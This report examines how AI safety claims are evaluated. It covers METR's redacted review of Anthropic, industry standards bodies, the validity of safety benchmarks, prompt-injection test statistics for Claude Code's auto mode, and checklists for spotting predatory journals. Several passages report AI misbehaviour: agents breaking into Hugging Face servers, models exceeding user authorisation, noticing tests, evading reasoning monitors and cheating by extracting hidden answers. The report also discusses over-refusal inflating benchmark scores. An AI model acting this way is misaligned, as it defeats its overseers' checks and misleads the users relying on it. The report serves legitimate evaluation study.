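On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks on it, from August 12 to October 29, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the gain came from using AI.

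Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. These redaction rights went far beyond the narrow categories in the October announcement, perhaps because the study had begun two months earlier. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had affected the evidence, and include a table of what it could and could not discuss.

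Outside evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose, but METR kept editorial control. The later study concerned how Anthropic improves its models, which is the information its competitors would most want.

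A committee of the British House of Commons has since tried to see the missing evidence. On November 27, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In the same letter, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

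Anthropic's reason for keeping the material from competitors has some merit, including on safety grounds, if publishing it would speed up a race the company says it wants to slow. It is a weaker reason to withhold the material from a legislature that offers to keep it confidential. If the committee's own advisers could read the material, the public would no longer depend on one evaluator's judgement.

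#### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw.

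Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic set out the terms, and the promise not to veto publication answers part of the objection. METR's critical reviews are also evidence against the idea that friendship has silenced it. But the point about authority still stands, because a bank inspector works for a state that can fine the bank or shut it, whereas METR can only publish. Anthropic also decides which evaluators to let in. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

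In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR, writing in a personal capacity, raises a different worry, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute. Even a fully independent evaluator would have to rely on judgement, so Cotra wants the underlying evidence made public. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, likewise told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

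METR examined how Anthropic manages severe risks, so a school district cannot determine from that review whether a chatbot built on an Anthropic model is suitable for pupils.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal first reported that three OpenAI safety researchers had lost their jobs, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

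The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI gave how Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the firing, without further detail (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak answered that "talking to METR" was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

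OpenAI says that an investigation found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information without authorisation, and an employer can enforce a real rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared, so outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts.

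The dispute matters for outside evaluation whichever side is right. The researchers fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, METR could keep its formal access to OpenAI and still learn less, and readers of its next report could not tell. A written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator, with protection for those who follow it, would reduce this problem and give the company a clearer basis for disciplining anyone who broke it.

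### A standards body run by the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have proposed going further by creating a common standards body. The idea gained attention in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. That month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the companies' work on September 15. By the end of the month, the body's reported name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*,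 2026).

Supporters hope that such a body could work faster than a government agency and stay independent of politicians. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the companies' plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta would have had a commercial reason to object to rules that three of its rivals drafted.

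Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomes outside evaluation but doubts that it is enough. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Bogen said that evaluators also need measurement standards, a channel for reporting failed checks to people outside the company, and a requirement that companies fix what the evaluators find. Without these, Bogen warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". The article also reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators.

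| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who sees the raw results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SOC 2 or ISO audit | The company | The company | The auditor and the company | The company decides who may read the audit report |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Nobody, since assignment was random | A central pool | The auditor, with staff repeating a sample | The auditor reported to the regulator |
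| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free model use from companies | METR's team | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Proposed standards body | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Because of the last row, it is too early to support or dismiss the body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in general terms that design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator works. An industry body could collect fees from every developer, assign evaluators at random and pay others to repeat their tests, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Or it could let each company pick an evaluator from an approved list and keep the results private, in which case its evaluations would amount to ordinary audits.

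The comparison with FINRA also leaves out much of what gives FINRA its power. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the American public to join. FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves its rules. Members pay most of its costs, so industry funding alone need not make a regulator ineffective. A voluntary AI body would have none of FINRA's legal backing unless Congress provided it, and a developer that disliked a finding could leave.

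## What does a good score on a safety test show?

A buyer usually sees the result of a safety test as a score, which records how one version of an AI system did on one set of tasks. But a school district buying a filter wants to know how it will behave with the district's own pupils next year. Whether the score helps with that depends on what the test measured, which cases it included and whether the testers used the product being sold.

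### Ability under another name

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflect how capable a model is in general, which would let developers pass off gains in ability as gains in safety. The researchers checked this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
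2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores on which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, gave each model a single capability score. If *B<sub>ij</sub>* is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that test's weight, the capability score is the sum of *w<sub>j</sub>B<sub>ij</sub>* over all 12 tests.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, about zero if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping the top two lowers it from 100% to 90%.

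The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. If the 12 tests had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only about 8% across many models. So a model that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others.

The average correlation between the ability tests was 67.5%. A safety benchmark above that level follows general ability about as closely as a typical ability test does. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

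| Safety area | Correlation above 40% | Low or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | None tested |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, clear questions 76.8% | BBQ, ambiguous questions −37.3%; CrowS-Pairs 28.5%; Discrim-Eval 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | None tested |
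| Supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | None tested |
| Calibration (compared with accuracy, not the capability score) | Brier score 95.5% | Root-mean-square calibration error 20.1% |
| Resistance to attack | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | Three kinds of jailbreak, −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Dangerous knowledge | None tested | WMDP, −81.1% to −87.5% |

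MT-Bench has 80 conversational questions, and an AI grades the answers in a way meant to match human preferences. People tend to prefer clever answers, so a more capable model gets a better "alignment" score.

The ethics results suggest that a model can identify what is right without doing it. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and more capable models did better. The sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats the answer the user seems to want, and more capable models did worse. They also did worse on WMDP, where a model loses points for correct answers that would help someone build a weapon.

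The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the questions. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score for a new model even if its confidence was no more reliable than the old model's.

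Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general ability. They also cautioned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test scored by coin toss would have a correlation near zero but measure nothing.

A score that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful to a buyer. If a more capable model gives patients fewer false answers, a hospital benefits whether or not anyone calls the improvement safety research. The study mainly shows who deserves credit for an improvement, which matters more to funders and legislators than to the hospital. Several of its researchers also had some stake in the results, because they had helped build HarmBench, the source of the jailbreak tests that came out well. However, the study also criticised ETHICS, a benchmark that one of them had led.

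### What later studies confirm and dispute

The models in that study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the best ones, so its percentages are out of date, but its premise has held up. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied a similar analysis to recent frontier models and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in their scores.

It is less clear which safety benchmarks follow ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell from records of an agent's actions if the agent behaved unsafely. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 71% when unsafe and harmless records counted equally. When the score counted only the harmless records that a model correctly recognised, the correlation was 85% among the first nine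 models tested, but fell to 16% once more models were added. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is better than nine but may still be too few for a stable estimate.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on the developer. Ability therefore does not fully explain differences in safety, and a good test could in principle identify the developers that do better on safety.

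A more basic flaw in R-Judge's official score is that a program can beat some real models by answering "unsafe" every time. The score is an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, with precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. The program catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, so a buyer who relied on the official ranking would choose the program over them, even though all five could to some extent tell unsafe records from harmless ones.

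Different safety benchmarks can also rank the same models in very different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement on a larger scale, across eight benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, estimates each candidate's ability, each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. A single "safety" ability explained 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses,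 how truthful it is and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context.

Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly at answering harmless requests that look suspicious. The suite has five tests of refusing harmful requests and only one of answering harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's average score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. For example, a school filter that blocked every message about the body would stop some dangerous replies, but it would also stop pupils from asking about puberty.

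Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost. The short version has the same faults as the full one, but an outside tester could afford to use it to check the score after every update.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which catalogues 40 benchmarks, reports that in several of them agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A vendor's good score for identifying unsafe actions therefore doesn't show that its agent avoids them.

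### What most benchmarks leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found several common faults:

- 81% test only for risks that researchers already know about, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts.
- 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, so a mildly offensive reply and instructions for building a weapon may each count as one failure.
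- 89% use a fixed set of data, which a model may have seen during training.
- 68% test single exchanges and not whole conversations, although the filters in some AI toys weakened as a conversation went on.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as trends rather than precise measurements. They examined the benchmarks' design and did not measure how well each one predicts real accidents.

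They make ten recommendations to benchmark designers. Designers should state which risks a test omits, look for new kinds of failure, and treat known weaknesses of machine learning as safety problems. They should estimate how often each failure would happen in real use, how severe it would be, and how uncertain those estimates are. They should also define "safety" openly, record exact versions and settings, draw test cases from real use, and revise the test with help from the people it affects.

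Following the advice about real use, a buyer should consider how often people make harmful requests as well as how often a model refuses them. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of harmful requests about self-harm. These requests made up about 0.05% of messages in a large collection of real conversations, so the model would fail on about one message in 90,000. For hateful content, the same calculation gives about one in 15,000. (The paper's results for violence and sexual content match its formula only if two of the inputs are swapped, which looks like a mistake.) A school's figures could be very different. If one in 100 messages from its pupils were a harmful request about self-harm, the same model would fail on about one message in 4,500.

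A calculation like this can also mislead a reader who sees only the result. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from AI replies to American teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. Their estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times their estimate for Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5% of cases. The difference comes mainly from the assumption that many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimates can help a public health official decide where to act first, but they would be a poor reason for a school to choose one model over the other.

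### Zero failures in 720 attempts

Readers can easily conclude too much from a perfect score. In August 2026, Anthropic published a perfect score for auto mode, a feature of its programming assistant, Claude Code. In auto mode, a separate AI check reviews each action the assistant is about to take and blocks risky ones, so the user does not have to approve every step. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the assistant reads.

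Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm used 72 attack scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic and tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. The test is only partly independent because Anthropic paid for it and published the result.

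A system can have zero failures in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all 720 attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>720</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is 0.42%. At any higher rate, a perfect score would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 0.42% the 95% upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

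Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, however, because a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. If the repeats added no information, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the upper bound would be 1 − 0.05<sup>1/72</sup>, or about 4.1%. The appropriate bound is between 0.42% and 4.1%, depending on how much results vary between attempts at the same scenario. Anthropic's document gives no bound, so a reader who sees "0 of 720" could assume the lower one.

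Neither bound covers an attacker who invents new attacks, because both assume the 72 scenarios are a random sample of what users will face. An attacker looks for whatever works and can also try many times. If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 250 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The test also provides little evidence of how well auto mode works. With auto mode and other safeguards off, the Claude models let through 0.09% of the attacks on average. If each of three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model, the success rate was 19.03% without OpenAI's automatic review and 5.83% with it. The comparison favours Anthropic, but according to a footnote, OpenAI had just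 released a new version of its review feature that could change the results.

To its credit, Anthropic published less flattering results in the same document.

| Test of auto mode | What it had to stop | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Hidden instructions, in 72 scenarios tried ten times each | 0% |
| Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Artificial attacks designed to expose its weaknesses | 7%, after Anthropic had made improvements |
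| Study with 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per tester | 11% |

Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately hard. In the study with paid testers, people approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands, so auto mode did much better than the human check it replaces. That comparison is the most useful for a company deciding whether to switch auto mode on. A buyer learns much more about the product from all three results than from the zero alone.

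Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, called these "big claims" and said he would "love to believe" that Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude. That is a reasonable response to one good test result.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its user authorised. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A buyer who read only the announcement would not have seen this caution.

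### The version tested and the version sold

The 48% in that comparison came from GPT-5.6 Sol running without its production safeguards, the protections its customers normally get. The comparison may fairly measure how the underlying models differ, but it does not show how much safer a customer would be after switching.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's settings can affect its score. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. One early variant, with the separate filters around the model switched off, rarely refused a set of biology requests that it should have refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. Someone could therefore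 have reported either a very bad score or a perfect one for "GPT-6.2 Astra", depending on the variant tested. A vendor that builds a school chatbot on such a model needs to say which of the developer's safeguards are active in its product.

A seller can also extend a tested feature to products that the test didn't cover. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps, and added a note that the data in its August document was specifically for Claude Code. The note is easy to overlook, and another vendor might not have included it.

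Products also change after the test. In October 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate safety document for an update to two models that kept their names. Some changes are not announced. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that companies hosting a model can alter its behaviour without changing its name, for example by compressing it to save money. Researchers face the same problem, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting which version they tested.

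A technically able buyer can check for such changes by saving a product's answers to a fixed set of questions, then asking the same questions later and comparing. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this with 500 questions, they correctly identified 13 of 14 models from the models' answers. A model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so a few differences are normal, but many would be a good reason to ask the vendor what has changed.

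### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. One sign of it is that the model's written reasoning mentions that the situation looks like a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

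Signs that a model has detected a test make a good score less informative, because a model that is safe only when it detects a test would get the same score as one that is always safe. The signs do not prove that the model behaves worse when it detects no test. Counting them can also miss cases, since a model may detect a test without writing anything about it. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra already did this and expects later versions always to detect when someone is testing them. That is a commentator's forecast, but a buyer cannot rule it out from a published score.

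Some models also cheat on tests. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. These tests measured ability, not safety, but a model that looks for hidden answers in ability tests may also do so in safety tests.

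Evaluators have some ways to detect altered behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for implausible patterns, such as a model failing easy questions but passing hard ones. When set to wrongly flag one in ten unaltered models, the check caught at least 90% of cases in which a model became cautious only on certain questions, but just 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout. Also comparing the results with the model's earlier record raised detection to at least 94% in every case. The researchers did not test models trained to evade such checks, which would probably be harder to catch.

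Testers can also make a test look more like ordinary use. GAO's staff hid their testing from the chatbot companies, and OpenAI simulated internal traffic from its coding tool to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would misbehave. A school district could similarly give a tester real conversations from its pupils, with names and other private details removed.

### Questions to ask about a score

If a vendor tells the district that its filter "scored 99% on a leading safety benchmark", staff can ask the following questions without training in statistics.

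- **What counted as a failure?** The vendor should be able to show some of the 1% and explain how serious those failures were.
- **How many harmless messages did the filter block?** If the vendor did not measure this, the filter may have scored well by blocking nearly everything.
- **What would the chatbot score without the filter?** If the answer is 98.9%, the district would be paying for very little.
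- **How many different situations did the test include?** A thousand attempts at ten situations is a much smaller test than it sounds.
- **Did the test include long conversations with people of our pupils' age?** A filter that works on single questions from adults may not work for a lonely 13-year-old who has been typing for an hour.
- **Was it the version and settings that we will get?** The vendor should name both, and say whether it will repeat the test when it or the developer of the underlying model changes something.
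- **Who wrote the questions, who paid for the test and who decided to publish the result?** If the vendor did all three, the score is self-report.
- **Could the vendor or the model have seen the questions beforehand?** Public benchmarks have often been online for years, so a score on new, unpublished questions is worth more.
- **What other tests did you run, and how did the filter do?** A vendor that has run only one test knows little about its own product, and one that has run several should be willing to show the worst result.

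## What have studies of predatory journals learned about checklists and blacklists?

A buyer who can't get good answers about a test score may turn to a checklist of warning signs or a list of approved vendors. Scholarly publishing has more than fifteen years of experience with both. Scientific journals are supposed to have independent experts check each paper before publication, which is called peer review. Authors and readers rarely see this happen, so a predatory journal can take an author's fee, skip the review and publish a paper that looks like any other. Researchers have measured how well outsiders can spot these journals. Buyers of AI safety products face a similar problem, and no other version of it has been studied so closely.

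### A definition that leaves out peer review

In April 2019, 43 people from ten countries, including publishers, funders, librarians and patients, met in Ottawa to agree on what a predatory journal is. Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019), in *Predatory journals*, describe the result, which took 12 hours of discussion and three rounds of a structured survey. Under the group's definition, predatory journals and publishers put their own interest ahead of scholarship and show one or more of four characteristics:

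- false or misleading information, such as a fake impact factor (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal) or a misleading list of editors;
- departures from best editorial and publishing practice, such as having no policy on retracting faulty papers;
- a lack of transparency, for example about fees or how editors reach decisions;
- aggressive and indiscriminate solicitation, such as repeated flattering emails to researchers in unrelated fields.

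The group left out the quality of peer review, although poor review is the main complaint against these journals. It judged this "currently impossible to assess", because many legitimate journals also keep their reviews private. Aromataris and Stern (2020), in *Supporting a definition of predatory publishing*, call the omission controversial. The group also left out intent to deceive, partly because outsiders struggle to tell a dishonest journal from one that is short of money.

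These choices were reasonable, but they have a drawback. A journal could tidy up its website and stop sending spam, yet still skip peer review. It would still meet the definition because it would be making a false claim about its reviews, but an outsider would find that very hard to show. The participants answered that the burden of proof rests on the journal.

### Which warning signs tell journals apart

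Shamseer, Moher and colleagues (2017), in *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals*, compared the websites of 93 suspected predatory journals with those of 199 presumed legitimate journals, of which 99 were open-access (free to read) and 100 were subscription. One assessor recorded 56 items for each journal and a second checked them.

| What the website showed | Suspected predatory | Open access | Subscription |
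|---|---|---|---|
| Editors whose link to the journal the assessors could not verify | 73% | 2% | 1% |
| Spelling or grammar errors | 66% | 6% | 3% |
| Distorted or possibly unauthorised images | 63% | 5% | 1% |
| Promise of rapid publication | 41% | 16% | 9% |
| Retraction policy | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| Statement that the journal uses peer review | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| ISSN, the standard serial number for periodicals | 98% | 96% | 72% |
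| Instructions for authors | 97% | 99% | 97% |

A newcomer might look first for the three items at the bottom, but they are nearly useless. A statement about peer review has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 when the comparison group is open-access journals. An ISSN has a ratio slightly below 1. Like a DOI, it shows only that somebody registered something.

Most of the signs that did separate the groups are signs of carelessness, such as spelling errors and blurry logos. A publisher can fix these in an afternoon, and a language model can now proofread for almost nothing. The check on editors is harder to defeat. Assessors searched online for three of the editors each journal named and looked for any mention of the journal in the editors' own profiles. A journal that lists a professor without permission cannot easily add itself to the professor's university page.

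The median publication fee was also lower, at $100 for the suspected journals that stated a fee, compared with $1,866 for the open-access journals. A journal that does no reviewing can afford to charge less, but so can an honest journal in a poor country. Of the suspected journals that gave an address, 75% were in low- or lower-middle-income countries, compared with 20% of the open-access journals and none of the subscription ones. Shamseer and colleagues acknowledge that some spelling errors may come from translation into English. Some of these warning signs may therefore partly reflect poverty.

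The study is also somewhat circular. The researchers took their suspected predatory journals from a blacklist kept by the librarian Jeffrey Beall, and drew some of their 56 items from Beall's criteria. If Beall listed journals partly because their websites looked unprofessional, a study of those journals was bound to find unprofessional websites. The percentages reliably show how listed journals differed from the others in 2014 and 2015. They are weaker evidence about predatory journals in general, because those with polished websites may never have been listed.

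### Ninety-three checklists

Many people have turned such warning signs into checklists for authors. *Checklists to detect potential predatory biomedical journals* (Cukier, Helal and colleagues, 2020) found 93: 53 through databases of published articles, 30 on university library websites and 10 on YouTube. The checklists had 11 items on average, and the longest had 64. A user could finish most within five minutes.

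Only two of the 93 checklists weighted some items more than others, so on the rest a typing error counts as much as an invented editorial board. Only three specified how many warning signs make a journal predatory. An author who ticks four of eleven boxes on one of the other 90 can't tell from the result whether to submit the paper.

Cukier and colleagues rated just three of 93 checklists as evidence-based, and their standard was not strict. A checklist had to meet three of five conditions, and it could satisfy one of them by fitting on a single page. Shamseer and colleagues' list of warning signs drew on data from 292 journals but failed, partly because nobody had reported testing it with users. Another of the 93 checklists had itself appeared in a potentially predatory journal. According to Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, a 2021 study examined four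 checklists that others had rated as evidence-based and found that nobody had assessed any of them for reliability or validity. Nobody knew, therefore, whether two people using the same checklist would reach the same verdict, or whether the verdict would be right.

The checklists also tended to emphasize the wrong things. While 91% covered a journal's operations, only 43% covered the quality of the papers it had already published. Those papers are the best public evidence of whether anyone reviews them, but judging them takes expertise and more than five minutes.

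### Beall's list and its rivals

A list saves its users the work of judging each journal themselves. Beall, who worked at the University of Colorado Denver and coined the term "predatory" for such publishers, kept a public list of journals and publishers, which he classed as potential, possible or probable predators. The list became the standard source for researchers and drew a good deal of anger.

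Publishers on Beall's list were angry, and several threatened legal action, but scholars objected too. Beall did not always make clear which criteria a journal had failed, or how the journals to examine were chosen. Critics also complained that the list mixed fraudulent journals with merely weak or new ones, especially journals from poorer countries that could not afford to join professional associations. Some of the criteria also fitted established journals. In October 2015 Beall added Frontiers, a well-known Swiss open-access publisher. Beall took the list down in 2017, and Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2019), in *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing*, think lawsuits were probably the reason. An anonymous academic has since maintained a copy.

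Strinzel and colleagues compared that copy with three other lists as they stood in December 2018. These were a blacklist sold by the company Cabells and two whitelists, which name journals that seem legitimate. One whitelist was also from Cabells, and the other was from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a free index run by a non-commercial community. Of the 1,404 individual journals on Beall's list, only 234 were also on Cabells' blacklist, which had 10,671.

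Direct contradictions were rarer. Of the more than 12,000 journals DOAJ approved, 41 were on Beall's list and 37 were on Cabells' blacklist. DOAJ also included 29 publishers from Beall's list, among them Frontiers and an imprint of OMICS. In 2019, a US federal judge ordered OMICS to pay more than $50 million over deceptive claims about its operations and fees. So when the lists disagree, the blacklist may be too harsh or the whitelist too generous, and readers cannot tell which from the lists alone.

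The researchers then asked how an outsider could check each of the lists' 198 criteria. A single source was enough for 45% of them, such as DOAJ's rule that a journal should clearly display its ISSN. Another 21% required a subjective judgement, such as Beall's question about whether a publisher spends enough on preventing misconduct by authors. Among criteria about peer review, 57% required such a judgement. All four lists seemed to favour what was easy to verify over the quality of the reviewing. This makes a list more consistent, since two assessors will agree on whether a website shows an ISSN. It also makes it easier for a dishonest publisher to get onto the list, since it can display an ISSN too.

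### Testing journals with a bad paper

A more direct test of whether a journal reviews papers is to send it one it should reject. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake medical paper with serious, obvious flaws to 304 open-access journals, using invented authors and universities. According to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), 167 of the journals came from DOAJ, 121 from Beall's list and 16 from both. By the time Bohannon's article went to press, 157 had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it, and 29 appeared to be defunct.

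Cobey, Rice and colleagues (2020) report in *Stress testing journals* that 69% of the journals only on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 38% of those only in DOAJ. Beall's list was therefore informative, and DOAJ's approval was much less reassuring than it looked. Even the rejections were not always a sign of careful review. The BMJ (2013) reported that only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised the flaws, and 16 of those 36 journals accepted the paper anyway.

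Reputation was also a poor guide. In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), Bohannon reported that journals hosted by Sage and Elsevier, two of the largest academic publishers, accepted his fake paper. *PLOS ONE*, an open-access journal that critics had accused of weak quality control, gave the fake paper some of its most rigorous scrutiny.

An acceptance is strong evidence that a journal's review failed on that occasion. But Bohannon sent the paper only to open-access journals, as Brembs pointed out on a blog, so the sting could not show that they were worse than subscription journals. Cobey and colleagues also criticise how Bohannon selected the targets. Still, the sting had more effect than years of checklists, and led DOAJ to make every journal in its index apply again.

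In *Predatory journals recruit fake editor* (2017), Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues tested how journals choose editors by inventing an unqualified scholar and applying for editorial positions in that person's name. A journal that appointed the scholar had not checked the credentials of someone who would oversee its reviews. The test cannot show how a journal's real editors would handle a manuscript, and a journal that rejected the applicant might have had no vacancy.

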